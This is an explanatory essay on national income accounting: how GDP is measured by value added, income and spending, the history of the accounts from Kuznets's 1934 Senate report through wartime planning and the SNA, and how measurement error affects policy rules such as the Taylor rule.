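# National income accounting: how it made economies visible to governments, and what it misses as AI takes over production

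## What do national accounts measure, and how is GDP calculated?

National accounts are the linked set of tables that record a country's production, income, spending and wealth for a period, usually a quarter or a year. Their headline figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services the country produces in that period. Most countries compile their accounts under the System of National Accounts (SNA), a set of agreed recommendations on concepts, classifications and accounting rules (United Nations, *The System of National Accounts (SNA)*). The latest edition, from 2025, keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition.

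In the United States, the national accounts are compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, an agency of the Department of Commerce, which calls its tables the national income and product accounts (NIPAs). According to the Bureau's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), the tables help answer three questions: what the economy produces and who uses it, where income comes from and where it goes, and where the saving that pays for investment comes from. There are about 300 supporting tables, but most people only encounter one figure from them, GDP. In 2024, GDP was $29.3 trillion, of which household consumption made up $19.9 trillion, according to the Bureau's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies*.

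### Value added and the three routes to GDP

Adding up every firm's sales would greatly overstate production, because firms sell so much to one another. *Chapter 2* (2019) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis's handbook uses the example of a new car. The tyre plant counts the tyres as output, and the carmaker counts them again in the price of the car. The rubber, which the tyre plant bought from another firm, is counted three times. In 2007, total US output including duplicates was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

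National accountants remove the duplication by looking at what happens to each product. An intermediate input is a good or service that a producer uses up in making another, like the tyre at the car plant. The buyer of a final good consumes it, keeps it as a lasting asset or takes it abroad. The same tyre is a final good when a motorist buys it as a replacement, so whether a product is intermediate or final depends on the buyer. A producer's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the intermediate inputs it bought from other producers.

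A toy economy with three firms shows how this works. A forestry firm sells logs to a sawmill for 100. The sawmill cuts them into planks, sells 180 worth to a furniture maker and exports another 40. The furniture maker also imports hinges for 20 and makes furniture worth 320. Households buy 260 of that, and the sawmill buys the remaining 60 as workbenches that will last for years. This economy has no taxes and no government.

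| | Forestry firm | Sawmill | Furniture maker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output sold | 100 | 220 | 320 | 640 |
| Intermediate inputs | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Value added | 100 | 120 | 120 | 340 |
| Wages | 60 | 80 | 90 | 230 |
| Operating surplus | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |

The production route adds up value added across the firms: 100 + 120 + 120 = 340.

The income route adds up what people and firms earned from producing. Wages come to 230 and operating surplus (roughly, profit before interest and depreciation) to 110, which again makes 340. Statisticians call this total gross domestic income (GDI). In a real economy it also includes taxes on production and imports, less subsidies.

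The spending route adds up purchases by final users, using the identity that appears in every economics textbook:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption. I is investment, which covers lasting assets such as buildings, machines and software, plus any change in firms' stocks of unsold goods. G is what government spends on providing services and on its own investment. G excludes state pensions because the government gets no good or service in return. That money enters C when pensioners spend it. X is exports and M is imports. For the toy economy, the sum is 260 + 60 + 0 + 40 − 20 = 340.

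The totals agree because they measure the same transactions from different sides. Whatever a final buyer pays becomes either income for someone in the country or a payment to a foreign supplier, and the identity subtracts the foreign part.

Imports don't reduce GDP, though the minus sign in front of M leads many people to think they do. The price of the furniture already includes the 20 worth of foreign hinges, so C and I together overstate what the country made, and subtracting M removes the excess. If a household buys a foreign chair for 30, C and M both rise by 30 and GDP doesn't change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the example of imported cars to add that the local dealer's margin is domestic value added, so that part of the price does stay in GDP.

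The sawmill bought its workbenches from another producer, just as it bought its logs, but the table does not subtract them from the sawmill's value added because they last. American statisticians treat a produced asset as fixed investment if a producer uses it repeatedly for more than a year, and they treat anything used up sooner as an intermediate input. If they counted the workbenches as intermediate inputs, the sawmill's value added would fall from 120 to 60, investment (I) would fall to zero, and GDP would be 280 whichever way it was calculated, even though the same goods had been produced. A decision about classification can therefore change GDP by the full amount of the spending in question.

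The "gross" in gross domestic product means that the figure includes the wear and obsolescence of existing assets; deducting these gives net domestic product. "Domestic" means that production is counted where it happens. All the value added by a Japanese-owned car plant in the United States counts toward American GDP, including the profit that goes to Japan. The older measure, gross national product, counts income by where the owners and workers reside, so the American figure would leave that profit out.

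### Where the numbers come from

In practice, no one observes every transaction, so the two totals don't match exactly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds the spending total (GDP) and the income total (GDI) from different records, each with its own timing and gaps, and publishes the difference as the "statistical discrepancy". It generally considers the spending data more reliable. It also publishes the average of GDP and GDI, after several studies concluded that the average better measures growth in a given period.

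Few of those records were created to measure GDP. The first estimate for a quarter comes out about a month after the quarter ends, before many of the survey results are available. The Bureau of Economic Analysis fills the gaps with data that tend to move with the missing items. For funeral services, it uses the number of deaths. For legal services, the first estimate relies on employment figures, and survey data on law firms' receipts come in later. For a fair number of items, the listed method is "judgmental trend", which roughly means that the agency uses its judgment to extend past trends.

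The technique behind this is extrapolation from an indicator. In an example from *Chapter 4* (2023) of the handbook, the Bureau of Economic Analysis starts with a component that was $256.7 in the last quarter covered by annual data. An indicator series then rises by 20 percent, so the estimate for the new quarter is $308.0. This works as long as the component and the indicator keep moving together.

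### What counts as production

Before valuing output, national accountants need a rule for which activities count as production. This rule is called the production boundary. Under the SNA, production is an activity that a person or organisation controls and takes responsibility for, using labour, capital, goods and services to make an output. Felling wild trees in a forest therefore counts as production, but their natural growth does not.

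*Production Boundary of the SNA*, a page from CISSTAT, the statistical committee of the Commonwealth of Independent States, reproduces the 2008 list of what counts as production. The list includes anything a producer supplies to someone else, as well as goods that producers keep for themselves, so a farmer's potatoes count even if the farmer eats them. Software that a company writes for its own use also counts, but by convention a program written at home for the household's own use does not. The largest exclusion is unpaid household work such as cooking, cleaning and looking after relatives.

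Some exclusions are purely practical. Illegal gambling counts as production under the SNA's definition, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis leaves it out of the American accounts because people who run illegal businesses avoid producing data about them.

Many goods and services inside the production boundary have no price, so statisticians assign them one by rule, a procedure called imputation. The largest American case is housing. A tenant pays rent for shelter, while a homeowner gets the same service without paying anyone. If only actual rent counted, two neighbours in identical houses could raise GDP by swapping homes and paying each other rent, with no change in anyone's shelter. To prevent this, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Housing Services in the National Economic Accounts*, treats owners as landlords who rent to themselves at the going rate for similar homes. FRED's *Real housing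 output* (2025), a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the value added of owner-occupied housing at about $1.58 trillion for 2024, in 2017 prices.

Banks are the other big case. Many accounts carry no fee, and customers pay by accepting a low interest rate. If a safe government security yields 4 percent and a $10,000 deposit pays 1 percent, statisticians record the $300 difference as the price of the banking service. A service with a zero price can therefore still count toward GDP, but statisticians need a defensible way to value it and an agreement to do so.

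Government services such as policing and public schooling have no market price, so accountants value them at what they cost to provide: wages, purchased inputs and the depreciation of public buildings and equipment. As a result, a tax office that handles the same number of returns with half the staff will show a smaller output in current dollars.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis excludes capital gains from its measures of income because a rise in the price of an existing asset produces nothing new. If a company's shares triple in value, the gain is not counted in GDP.

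### From spending to quantities

Everything so far is in current dollars, and current dollars rise when prices rise. To find out whether the country produced more, statisticians split the change in spending into a change in prices and a change in quantities. For a single product the method is division:

quantity = spending / deflator

The deflator is a price index set to 100 in a reference year. In an example from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, spending on a product is $14 and its price index is 112, so the real quantity is $14 / 1.12 = $12.50 at reference-year prices. Statisticians get this quantity by dividing spending by the index rather than by counting units, so an error in the index causes an error in measured output.

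Real output is hard to measure because products change. Suppose a laptop costs $1,000 both this year and next, but next year's model is better in ways worth 25 percent more to a buyer. A statistician who adjusts for quality records a fall in the price index from 100 to 80 and real output of $1,000 / 0.80 = $1,250. Without the adjustment, real output would stay at $1,000. National accountants therefore count better quality as more output, and someone has to decide how much the quality has improved.

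Statisticians have several ways to decide, though according to the handbook "no method is perfect in every situation". The traditional matched-model method compares the price of exactly the same item from one period to the next. It works well for standardised goods and less well where models, prices and market shares change quickly. The attribute-cost method puts a money value on each improved feature, using figures from manufacturers or price-comparison sites. The hedonic method regresses prices on product characteristics (memory, speed, screen size) to estimate what the new features are worth.

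Then there is the problem of adding unlike things together. The handbook's example has two fruits:

| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | $0.20 | 20 | $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 | $0.10 | 20 | $0.20 |

Spending on fruit rises from $5.00 to $9.00, but part of that increase comes from higher prices. At year 1 prices, the year 2 basket would cost $6.00, so quantity grew by 20 percent ($6.00 / $5.00 = 1.200, the Laspeyres index). At year 2 prices, the year 1 basket would have cost $8.50, so quantity grew by 6 percent ($9.00 / $8.50 = 1.059, the Paasche index). Both calculations are correct. They differ because people bought fewer oranges and the price of oranges doubled, so the drop in orange purchases counts for more at year 2 prices.

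The Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two. With p for prices, q for quantities and Σ for a sum over all products, growth from year 0 to year 1 is

Q = √[ (Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀) ]

For the fruit, that is √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7 percent. The matching price index is 1.597, and the two multiply to 1.800, exactly the rise in spending. The choice of formula has some theoretical support. An article from the Bureau of Economic Analysis recounts how the economist W. Erwin Diewert showed that a class of formulas he named "superlative", which includes Fisher's, closely approximates the theoretically exact cost-of-living index.

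Over longer stretches, statisticians compute a Fisher link for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiply the links together, which is called chaining. Statistics Canada illustrates this with cheese and wine over four quarters. The price of wine drops from 22 to 12 while its quantity doubles, and the quantity of cheese grows slowly while its price rises. The three Fisher links are 1.088, 1.084 and 1.095, which give total growth of about 29 percent. Valuing all four quarters at the first quarter's prices would give 36 percent, and using the last quarter's prices would give 23 percent. These results differ so much because wine became much cheaper while people bought much more of it, which is the usual pattern with new technology. The United States used fixed base-year prices until 1996, and according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, they tended to overstate growth in the years after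 the base year.

Chained-dollar figures for the parts of GDP do not add up to the chained-dollar total. They also overstate the importance of goods whose prices fall sharply, such as computers. Current-dollar figures are therefore better for calculating an industry's share of the economy.

### What GDP does not measure

GDP measures production at market prices, not welfare. The United Nations' *Chapter 2*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), notes that the public uses GDP to gauge living standards despite "routine advice" against it, which the people who compile GDP have been giving for decades. If someone would have paid $500 for a medicine but gets it for $10, the purchase adds only $10 to GDP. GDP also does not show who receives the income.

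GDP also does not measure productive capacity, which is how much the economy could produce. An idle factory adds nothing to GDP, even if it could restart next month. When a hurricane flattens a town, rebuilding adds to GDP, but the loss of the original buildings is not subtracted.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott called a society "legible" when it had been simplified and recorded enough for officials to understand it. His examples include permanent surnames and land registers. National accounts do something similar for an economy by summarizing millions of transactions as consumption, investment, government purchases, exports and imports.

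"Observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. A system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from measurements taken over time. For example, someone with a log of a train's position can calculate its speed, but someone with only a log of its speed can't work out where it is. Productive capacity is a hidden state that economists have to infer from output, prices and employment. Even if each of those measurements is accurate, together they may not be enough to determine it.

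## How did governments come to see a whole economy in one set of accounts?

In 1930, officials in Washington had very little data for judging the state of the American economy. They followed freight train loadings and share prices, according to ZNetwork's *Lies Damn Lies and GDP*, a review of the journalist David Pilling's book on growth statistics. They also had the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, which covered factories and mines. Nobody could add these series up. A fall in freight loadings showed that the railways were carrying less coal and timber, but not what dentists or shop assistants were earning.

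Private researchers estimated national income, mostly for historical purposes. When the Senate took up the subject in 1931, the most comprehensive series, by Willford King of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body, still stopped at 1929. The senators were interested in the years from that point on (Kane 2012, *Measures and Motivations*). The Federal Trade Commission had published an official estimate in 1926, but Congress refused to fund more such research (College of Coastal Georgia, *How GDP Came to Be Part 2*).

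In June 1932 the Senate passed a resolution by Robert La Follette directing the Department of Commerce to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. La Follette wanted more federal spending to end the Depression, but deciding where to spend the money required more information than anyone was collecting, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). Rockoff's *On the Controversies behind the Origins of the Federal Economic Statistics* (2019) finds that other American official statistics also came out of bitter fights over who got what. The participants hoped that figures everyone accepted as neutral would prove their grievances just.

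### Kuznets's report to the Senate

No one at the Department of Commerce knew how to build such an estimate, so the NBER lent it the economist Simon Kuznets. *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, 2013) reports that he set up a small team in January 1933 that included his former student Robert Nathan, finished within a year, and added an extra estimate for 1932.

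*National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), a summary that the NBER published in June 1934, sets out the method. Kuznets wanted to measure the value of everything the country produced, less the materials and equipment used up in producing it. He calculated this from incomes. Industry by industry, the team added up wages, salaries, interest, dividends and what business owners withdrew for themselves, and called the sum "income paid out". It then added the profits that firms kept, or subtracted their losses, to get "income produced".

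| $ million | 1929 | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | 81,136 | 75,410 | 63,247 | 48,894 |
| Business savings or losses | 1,896 | −5,065 | −8,604 | −9,529 |
| Income produced | 83,032 | 70,345 | 54,643 | 39,365 |

Income paid out fell by 40 percent in three years, and income produced fell by 53 percent. In the slump of 1920–21, the only earlier decline in King's series, the drop had been 14.4 percent. The breakdown by type of income was as new as the total. In the industries where Kuznets could separate wages from salaries, wages fell by 60 percent and salaries by 41 percent, while property income across the whole economy fell by only 30 percent.

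Some of this drop came from falling prices, but Kuznets had no good price index to adjust for them. The best cost-of-living index covered only urban wage earners and used weights from a fifteen-year-old survey. He roughly guessed that the purchasing power of income paid out had dropped by perhaps 25 percent, and income produced at constant prices by 30 to 40 percent. Other parts of the estimate were even rougher. Farmers kept no record of what they took out of the farm to live on, so the team assumed that they paid themselves a wage. About 60 percent of all estimated business savings in 1929 depended on that assumption. American statisticians now count the rental value of owner-occupied homes, about $2.7 billion in 1930, but Kuznets left it out because he doubted that owning the house you live in was economic activity in the recognised sense.

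Kuznets warned in the Senate report against treating the total as a measure of welfare. In Kane's summary, money prices are an imperfect guide to what goods are worth to people, and the total leaves out what family members do for each other at home. Kuznets thought household work belonged in national income in principle but omitted it for lack of data. That same year, the economist Margaret Reid published a book on household production. The public bought more copies of the report than of the government's *Statistical Abstract*. By the end of 1934 Nathan was back at the Department of Commerce, running a permanent national income section.

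### Keynes and the inflationary gap

Whereas Kuznets had measured a disaster after it happened, John Maynard Keynes in Britain used national income to work out what would happen next, with even poorer data. In *How to Pay for the War* (1940), he complained that every government since the previous war had treated collecting essential facts "as a waste of money". He relied on private estimates by the economist Colin Clark, which the statistician Erwin Rothbarth updated for him.

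He argued that in peacetime, when people are out of work, extra spending leads to extra production. In a full-scale war, the government takes whatever extra the country can make, so the quantity of goods left for civilians is more or less fixed, however much money they have. If everyone earns 10 percent more and spends it on the same goods, prices rise by 10 percent and people can buy no more than before.

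Keynes then put numbers on it, for a year of war at pre-war prices:

| £ million | |
|---|---|
| Extra output from fuller employment and longer hours | 825 |
| Resources diverted from new investment and repairs | 450 |
| Sales of foreign assets and borrowing abroad | 350 |
| **Extra resources available** | **1,625** |
| **Extra government spending** | **1,850** |
| **Shortfall, to come out of civilian consumption** | **225** |

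Workers and owners would earn £825 million more from the extra output, but together they had to consume £225 million less than before. So about £1,050 million of income that they would otherwise spend had to be taxed or saved. Economists soon called this excess of spending power over available goods the inflationary gap, which rising prices would close if taxes or savings did not.

The figures were rough, and Keynes admitted to guesswork throughout. A chapter later he gives the fall in consumption as "at least" £175 million. But some of his conclusions would hold even if the figures were far off. He reckoned that, after allowing for existing taxes and likely savings, the government still had to find £950 million from private incomes. Confiscating all earnings above £500 a year would yield only £625 million, even if nobody responded by earning less. Wage earners would therefore have to contribute,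 and Keynes proposed taking much of their share as deferred pay, which they could spend after the war.

An appendix to *How to Pay for the War* sets out the estimates as balancing accounts. The government's income and outlay each come to £1,350 million, and private income and outlay each come to £5,300 million. The £80 million that the public lends the government appears as a receipt in the government's account and as part of private saving. In 1941 James Meade and Richard Stone used this kind of layout to prepare official accounts of British income and expenditure, which the government published in a white paper on war finance. Double entry gave statisticians a check that Kuznets's single column lacked, because the two sides would probably not match if a figure on one side was wrong.

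### The American dispute over war production

A month after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt announced production targets of 60,000 planes and 45,000 tanks for 1942, and 125,000 planes and 75,000 tanks for 1943. Later that month a new agency, the War Production Board, took charge of industrial mobilisation. Nathan chaired its Planning Committee, which first met on 20 February. Kuznets wrote feasibility studies for the committee and later headed its research section. *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (Civilian Production Administration, 1946) records the committee's discussions.

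The committee forecast national income at full capacity, estimated how much of it could go to munitions and military construction, and compared that amount with the cost of what the armed forces had ordered. It expected national income of about $105–110 billion in 1942 and $125 billion in 1943, of which perhaps $40 billion and $60 billion, respectively, could go to munitions and construction. By mid-March the orders stood at $62 billion for 1942 and $110 billion for 1943. Nathan made the point more simply, using monthly spending. The 1942 programme came to $75 billion including soldiers' pay, so spending would have to rise from $2.5 billion a month at the start of the year to about $10 billion a month by December.

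The parts of a weapon do not all arrive at the same rate, so overambitious targets would produce tanks without treads and planes without propellers, as Fogel and colleagues put it. Such targets would also draw steel and labour into new factories that would open too late to matter.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply, objected that the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply programme, though he conceded that the 1942 goals would probably slip by three months. By October the objective for 1943, including the expected backlog, was $97 billion. Kuznets put the feasible figure at $75 billion. Nobody wanted to cut aircraft, merchant ships or aid to allies, which took up $49 billion, so everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. On 13 October the Board decided to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the programme could not be achieved,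 and it later invited them to choose what to postpone until 1944. The services eventually accepted lower goals.

Fogel and colleagues call this use of national income accounting the economists' most important contribution to victory. Robert Fogel was a student of Kuznets, and the minutes give some reason to discount the praise a little. Stacy May, the Board's head of statistics, reported that copper was 26 percent short of requirements and aluminium 14 percent short, so counts of raw materials pointed to the same conclusion. Another member observed that the overall figures were averages that hid worse shortages in particular places. The committee could use national income to set a ceiling for tanks, ships and barracks taken together, but not to identify which factory would run out of propellers.

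### Whether government spending should count

While Kuznets argued with the generals, his successors at the Department of Commerce were changing his measure of national income. Milton Gilbert, who now directed the work, thought it made the war look harder to afford than it was.

According to Kane, analysts subtracted $13 billion of defence spending from 1941's national income of $94 billion, which left $81 billion for everything else. For 1943, they subtracted planned defence spending of $56 billion from a forecast national income of $110 billion, which left $54 billion. Civilian uses would apparently have to shrink by a third. Gilbert objected that defence spending and national income were not comparable, because the price of a tank covers the manufacturer's taxes and the wear on its machines, and national income excluded both. He proposed subtracting defence spending from gross national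 product (GNP), which included them. In 1941, national income was $94.7 billion and GNP was $119.5 billion.

GNP also came with a breakdown by use, which improved the outlook further. Gilbert estimated that 42 percent of the war output needed in 1943 would come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity, and 48 percent from cutting private investment and durable goods such as cars. Only about 10 percent would come from cutting food, clothing, services and civilian government.

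Kuznets disliked GNP because it counted everything the government bought as final output. Suppose a shipping firm charges its customers 100 and pays 10 of that in tax to fund the harbour police who guard its cargo. Under Gilbert's rule, output is 110, made up of 100 of shipping and 10 of policing. Kuznets would have counted only 100, because the policing is an input to the shipping, as tyres are to a new car, and the price customers pay already covers it. He argued that if GNP were the measure, public spending would raise measured growth by definition, whether or not anyone was better off.

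Philipp Lepenies writes, in an extract from his history of GDP posted by Columbia University Press, that Kuznets thought of national income as the incomes people receive, not as the total value of production. Kuznets wanted to leave out what he called regrettable necessities, such as the cost of commuting. In a 1937 passage, reprinted in part in Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle's GDP* (2014), he favoured estimates that would subtract "all expenses on armament". The economist Diane Coyle explains that he lost because a government about to rearm did not want a measure by which the economy shrank whenever military spending displaced civilian consumption.

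Gilbert and his colleague George Jaszi also made a practical argument. Nobody can say how much of a police patrol serves firms and how much serves households, and a statistician who tries to exclude regrettable purchases has to judge what people would have wanted in a different society. They preferred to classify purchases by buyer, counting whatever households and governments bought as final. Kuznets replied that any total meant to be more than a count of transactions needs some goal for economic activity, which someone has to choose. He was surely right about that. Gilbert's rule suited a treasury planning a war and was no more neutral than Kuznets's. But Kuznets's rule would have made the accounts depend on arguments that no statistical office could settle.

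The Department of Commerce built Gilbert's rule into the full system of accounts it published in 1947, and kept the rule after a sharp exchange of articles in 1948. By then the Employment Act of 1946 had given the federal government a role in stabilising the economy, and officials wanted the total to include taxes and public spending.

The concept of GNP predates the war. The economist Clark Warburton published an estimate of it in 1934, with business taxes included. This partly supports an article in ProMarket that traces GNP to efforts by Kuznets, his mentor Wesley Mitchell and their New Deal allies to tame the business cycle, rather than to the war. Still, the war seems to have determined which version became official.

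### From Marshall aid to a world standard

In 1948 the United States began sending Western Europe aid under the Marshall Plan, for which Congress allocated $12.4 billion over four years. The recipients formed the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) to administer the aid. Aid is easier to divide among countries that define national income the same way, so the OEEC began standardising their accounts. Gilbert moved to Paris to lead the work from 1950, alongside Stone and the American economists Richard and Nancy Ruggles.

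Their work contributed to the first edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations issued in 1953. It contained six standard accounts and twelve supporting tables, intended for use in any country. Its drafters had to decide how much unpaid production to include. According to *What is an economy?*, a history of women's work in national accounting, some statisticians had counted firewood collection, beer brewing and cooking in the preceding years, while many others did not consider these activities part of the economy.

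Speich (2011), in *The use of global abstractions*, links this standardisation to the end of empire. As British and French rule receded, economists drawing on Clark, Stone and Kuznets began to see the world as a set of comparable national economies, some rich and some poor.

The Soviet Union and its allies used a different system, called the material product system. Its statisticians followed Marx, and Adam Smith before him, and held that new value comes only from labour that makes material goods or brings them to their users. They counted the output of farms, factories, construction, freight and shops. They left out schools, hospitals, passenger travel, housing services and government offices, which in their view only used up income that others had produced. China used the system until the early 1990s.

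Suppose a country's farms, factories and builders produce 700, its freight and shops 100, its schools and hospitals 120, and its landlords, barbers and government offices 80. Ignoring depreciation, its GDP is 1,000 and its material product, which counts only the first two groups, is 800. If workers move from factories to hospitals, so that factories produce 50 less and hospitals 50 more, GDP stays at 1,000 but material product falls to 750. A planner with only that figure would see a recession. The belief that services were unproductive came before such accounts and shaped both the accounts and the plans, so the poor state of Soviet services can't simply be blamed on the accounts.

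### Did the statistics create "the economy"?

*Fixing the Economy*, by the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (1998), argues that "the economy" took shape between the 1930s and the 1950s as an object that states could picture, bound and manage. In Mitchell's view, producing models and statistics is part of what makes the economy a thing at all, even though they appear to represent something that exists apart from them. Defining the economy also meant deciding what lay outside it: "To create the economy meant also to create the noneconomic." His main examples of what lay outside are the household and the state.

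The history of the word supports Mitchell's argument. He writes in *Economy* that before the 1930s the term usually meant the careful management of resources, as on an estate. Rebrovick (2016), in *Seeing the Economy*, adds that Smith, Ricardo and Mill wrote of the market rather than "the economy". Mitra-Kahn (2011), in *Redefining the Economy*, instead dates the invention of the economy to the 1620s and treats GDP as merely its latest agreed definition. Mitchell has since revised his view. In *Capitalizing on the Economy*, he says it is misleading to picture the economy as a large object that statisticians created at the national level, and that the rise of the big corporation matters more.

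A simpler view is that the statisticians measured an economy that already existed. Kuznets opened his 1934 bulletin by saying that the economic changes since 1929 were "apparent to any observer without the assistance of statistical measurements". A quarter of the workforce had lost their jobs before he compiled his estimates. Copper was short in 1942 however anyone defined national income. Wartime intelligence may provide the strongest evidence. American economists at the Office of Strategic Services estimated Germany's national income from outside the country, and Fogel and colleagues report that the estimates proved highly accurate. It is hard to see how they could have been accurate if the economy existed only in statisticians' descriptions of it.

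Mitchell's argument works better for the household than for the state. From 1947 the American accounts put government purchases in the middle of the table, which was the whole point of Gilbert's campaign. The argument works best as a claim about politics. A senator in 1931 could demand help for farmers or banks, but nobody could hold a president responsible for a halving of national income, because nobody had the figure. States reached this point by different routes. Adam Tooze's *Statistics and the German State* (2001) follows German officials who were building their own picture of the national economy in the 1920s, without help from Keynes. Production, incomes and shortages were real before the accounts, but people had to construct a single total, and decide what it covered, before they could promise to make it grow.

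### How far Scott's "legibility" fits

In *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott uses German forestry to warn about legibility. Foresters learned to describe a forest by the timber it would yield, then replanted it in straight rows of one species to suit that description. After a generation or so the trees began to fail, because the soil had depended on everything the foresters had ignored. National accountants likewise record only the money value of things. Kuznets had the same complaint about Gilbert's rule, which records who paid for something but not what it did for anyone. The accounts also depend on older kinds of legibility. Kuznets could estimate corporate profits because companies already filed tax returns, but he had to guess what farmers lived on because they had no such paperwork.

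Scott's account fits national income poorly in other ways. An official can use a land register to find out who owns a field and tax them, but the national income figure for 1932 identifies nobody. A government that wants to act on it needs other records to reach people, whether to collect a tax or find a conscript. Kuznets could also count people without making them live differently, whereas Scott's peasants had to take permanent surnames.

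The disasters Scott describes also tend to follow when a powerful state trusts its simplified picture and overrides people with practical knowledge. In 1942, however, the military produced the overconfident plan, and economists used their crude totals to argue successfully against it.

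## How do governments steer by these figures, and how much error can they bear?

In 1942 American planners used national income to work out the limit on war production. Peacetime governments consult the accounts repeatedly, because each decision changes the economy that the next figures will describe. Statisticians publish figures for output and prices, which economists use to estimate the state of the economy. Officials then adjust interest rates, taxes or other policies, households and firms respond over the following months, and the statisticians measure again.

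The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets American interest rate policy. It meets eight times a year, with a staff forecast known for decades as the Greenbook. It steers the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. When the rate rises, borrowing costs more, so people spend less and inflation eventually slows. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, told a Senate committee in 1997 that the conditions that matter are those six to twelve months ahead, or even later. But the newest GDP figure covers a quarter that ended at least a month ago.

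Budgets follow the same loop more slowly, because a legislature has to vote on them. Part of the response is automatic, since benefit payments rise and tax revenue falls in a recession. To decide the rest, finance ministries need to know the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and potential output, the level an economy can sustain without rising inflation. Suppose a government has a deficit of 4 percent of GDP, and each point of output below potential adds half a point to the deficit. If output is 4 percent below potential, half the deficit will disappear when the economy recovers, but if output is already at potential, none of it will.

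### Enough instruments

Even a government with perfect figures can lack the means to act on them. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen explained in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that to hit several independent targets, a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments.

Suppose a government wants to raise output by 2 percent without changing inflation. Cutting interest rates by one point raises output by 1 percent and inflation by half a point, and so does cutting income tax by 1 percent of GDP. No mix of the two will work, because every extra 1 percent of output adds half a point of inflation. But if the government replaces the income tax cut with a sales tax cut that raises output by 1 percent and lowers inflation by half a point, that cut and a one-point interest rate cut together meet both targets.

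### Enough measurements

Control theory has a matching condition for what a government can know. Let x(t) be the state of the economy at time t, written as a list of n numbers. Let u(t) be the settings of the policy instruments and y(t) the measurements. In a linear system,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how policy moves it, and C which parts of it statisticians measure. A government knows its own policy, so it can subtract the effect of u. That leaves Cx(0) as the first measurement, CAx(0) as the second and CA²x(0) as the third. These are linear equations in the unknown starting state, and they have a unique solution only if the stacked matrix

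[ C ; CA ; CA² ; … ; CAⁿ⁻¹ ]

has full rank, meaning that it contains n independent rows. Further measurements add no new equations, because every higher power of A is a combination of the earlier ones.

Take an economy with two sectors. Firms in the first report their output and nobody measures the second, so C = [1 0]. Suppose that neither sector affects the other, and that each period the first keeps 90 percent of its size and the second 80 percent:

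A = [ 0.9 0 ; 0 0.8 ], so CA = [ 0.9 0 ]

The row CA is 0.9 times the row C, so the rank is 1. The published figures would be the same whether the unmeasured sector were worth 5 or 5,000.

Now suppose that each unit of the unmeasured sector adds 0.2 to the measured one in the next period:

A = [ 0.9 0.2 ; 0 0.8 ], so CA = [ 0.9 0.2 ]

The rank is 2. If measured output is 100 in two consecutive periods, then 100 = 0.9 × 100 + 0.2 × x₂, so the unmeasured sector must have started at 50. We can work this out from its effect on measured output, without surveying the sector itself.

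The rank condition is a yes-or-no test, but in practice a weak link is nearly as bad as none. If the link is 0.2 and the second reading is 1 too high, the estimate for the hidden sector rises from 50 to 55. If the link is 0.02, the same error raises it to 100. The economist also has to know the link's strength. Someone who believes it is 0.2 when it is 0.25 will get 62.5 instead of 50.

Potential output can't be observed directly either, so economists estimate it partly from inflation, which tends to rise when output is above potential.

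### What a two-point error does to interest rates

The best-known formula for turning these estimates into a decision comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the federal funds rate, p is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, all in percent. The first 2 is the inflation target. The second is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that Taylor assumed for an economy on target. With inflation at 2 percent and no output gap, r is 4 percent.

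Suppose inflation is 3 percent and officials believe that output is 2 percent below potential. The rule gives an interest rate of 3 − 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5 percent. If output is really at potential, the correct figure would have given 5.5 percent. A two-point error in the output gap therefore moves the interest rate by one point, or by two points in a later version of the rule that doubles the weight on the gap.

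Taylor wrote that operating a rule like this formula "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". But the formula very closely matched what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992, apart from a rate cut after the 1987 stock market crash, and it became a standard benchmark.

### How wrong the figures are when officials need them

Taylor had used data that nobody had when the Fed made its decisions. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1997), Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, calculated the interest rates the rule would have given at the time, using the staff's estimates of inflation, output and potential output for each quarter from 1987 to 1992. He compared these rates with those based on data available in late 1994. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached nearly 2 points in the worst quarter. Assuming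 that the federal funds rate would stay unchanged would have predicted it better than applying the rule to the Fed's own figures from the time.

Revisions can mislead historians too. In 1992 the Fed's rate was above the rule on the data available at the time, but below it on the later data. Some observers explained the apparently low rate as leniency towards an economy facing "financial headwinds", although the Fed was not being lenient by the figures it had. The version Orphanides published in 2001 also concludes that revised data give misleading descriptions of past policy.

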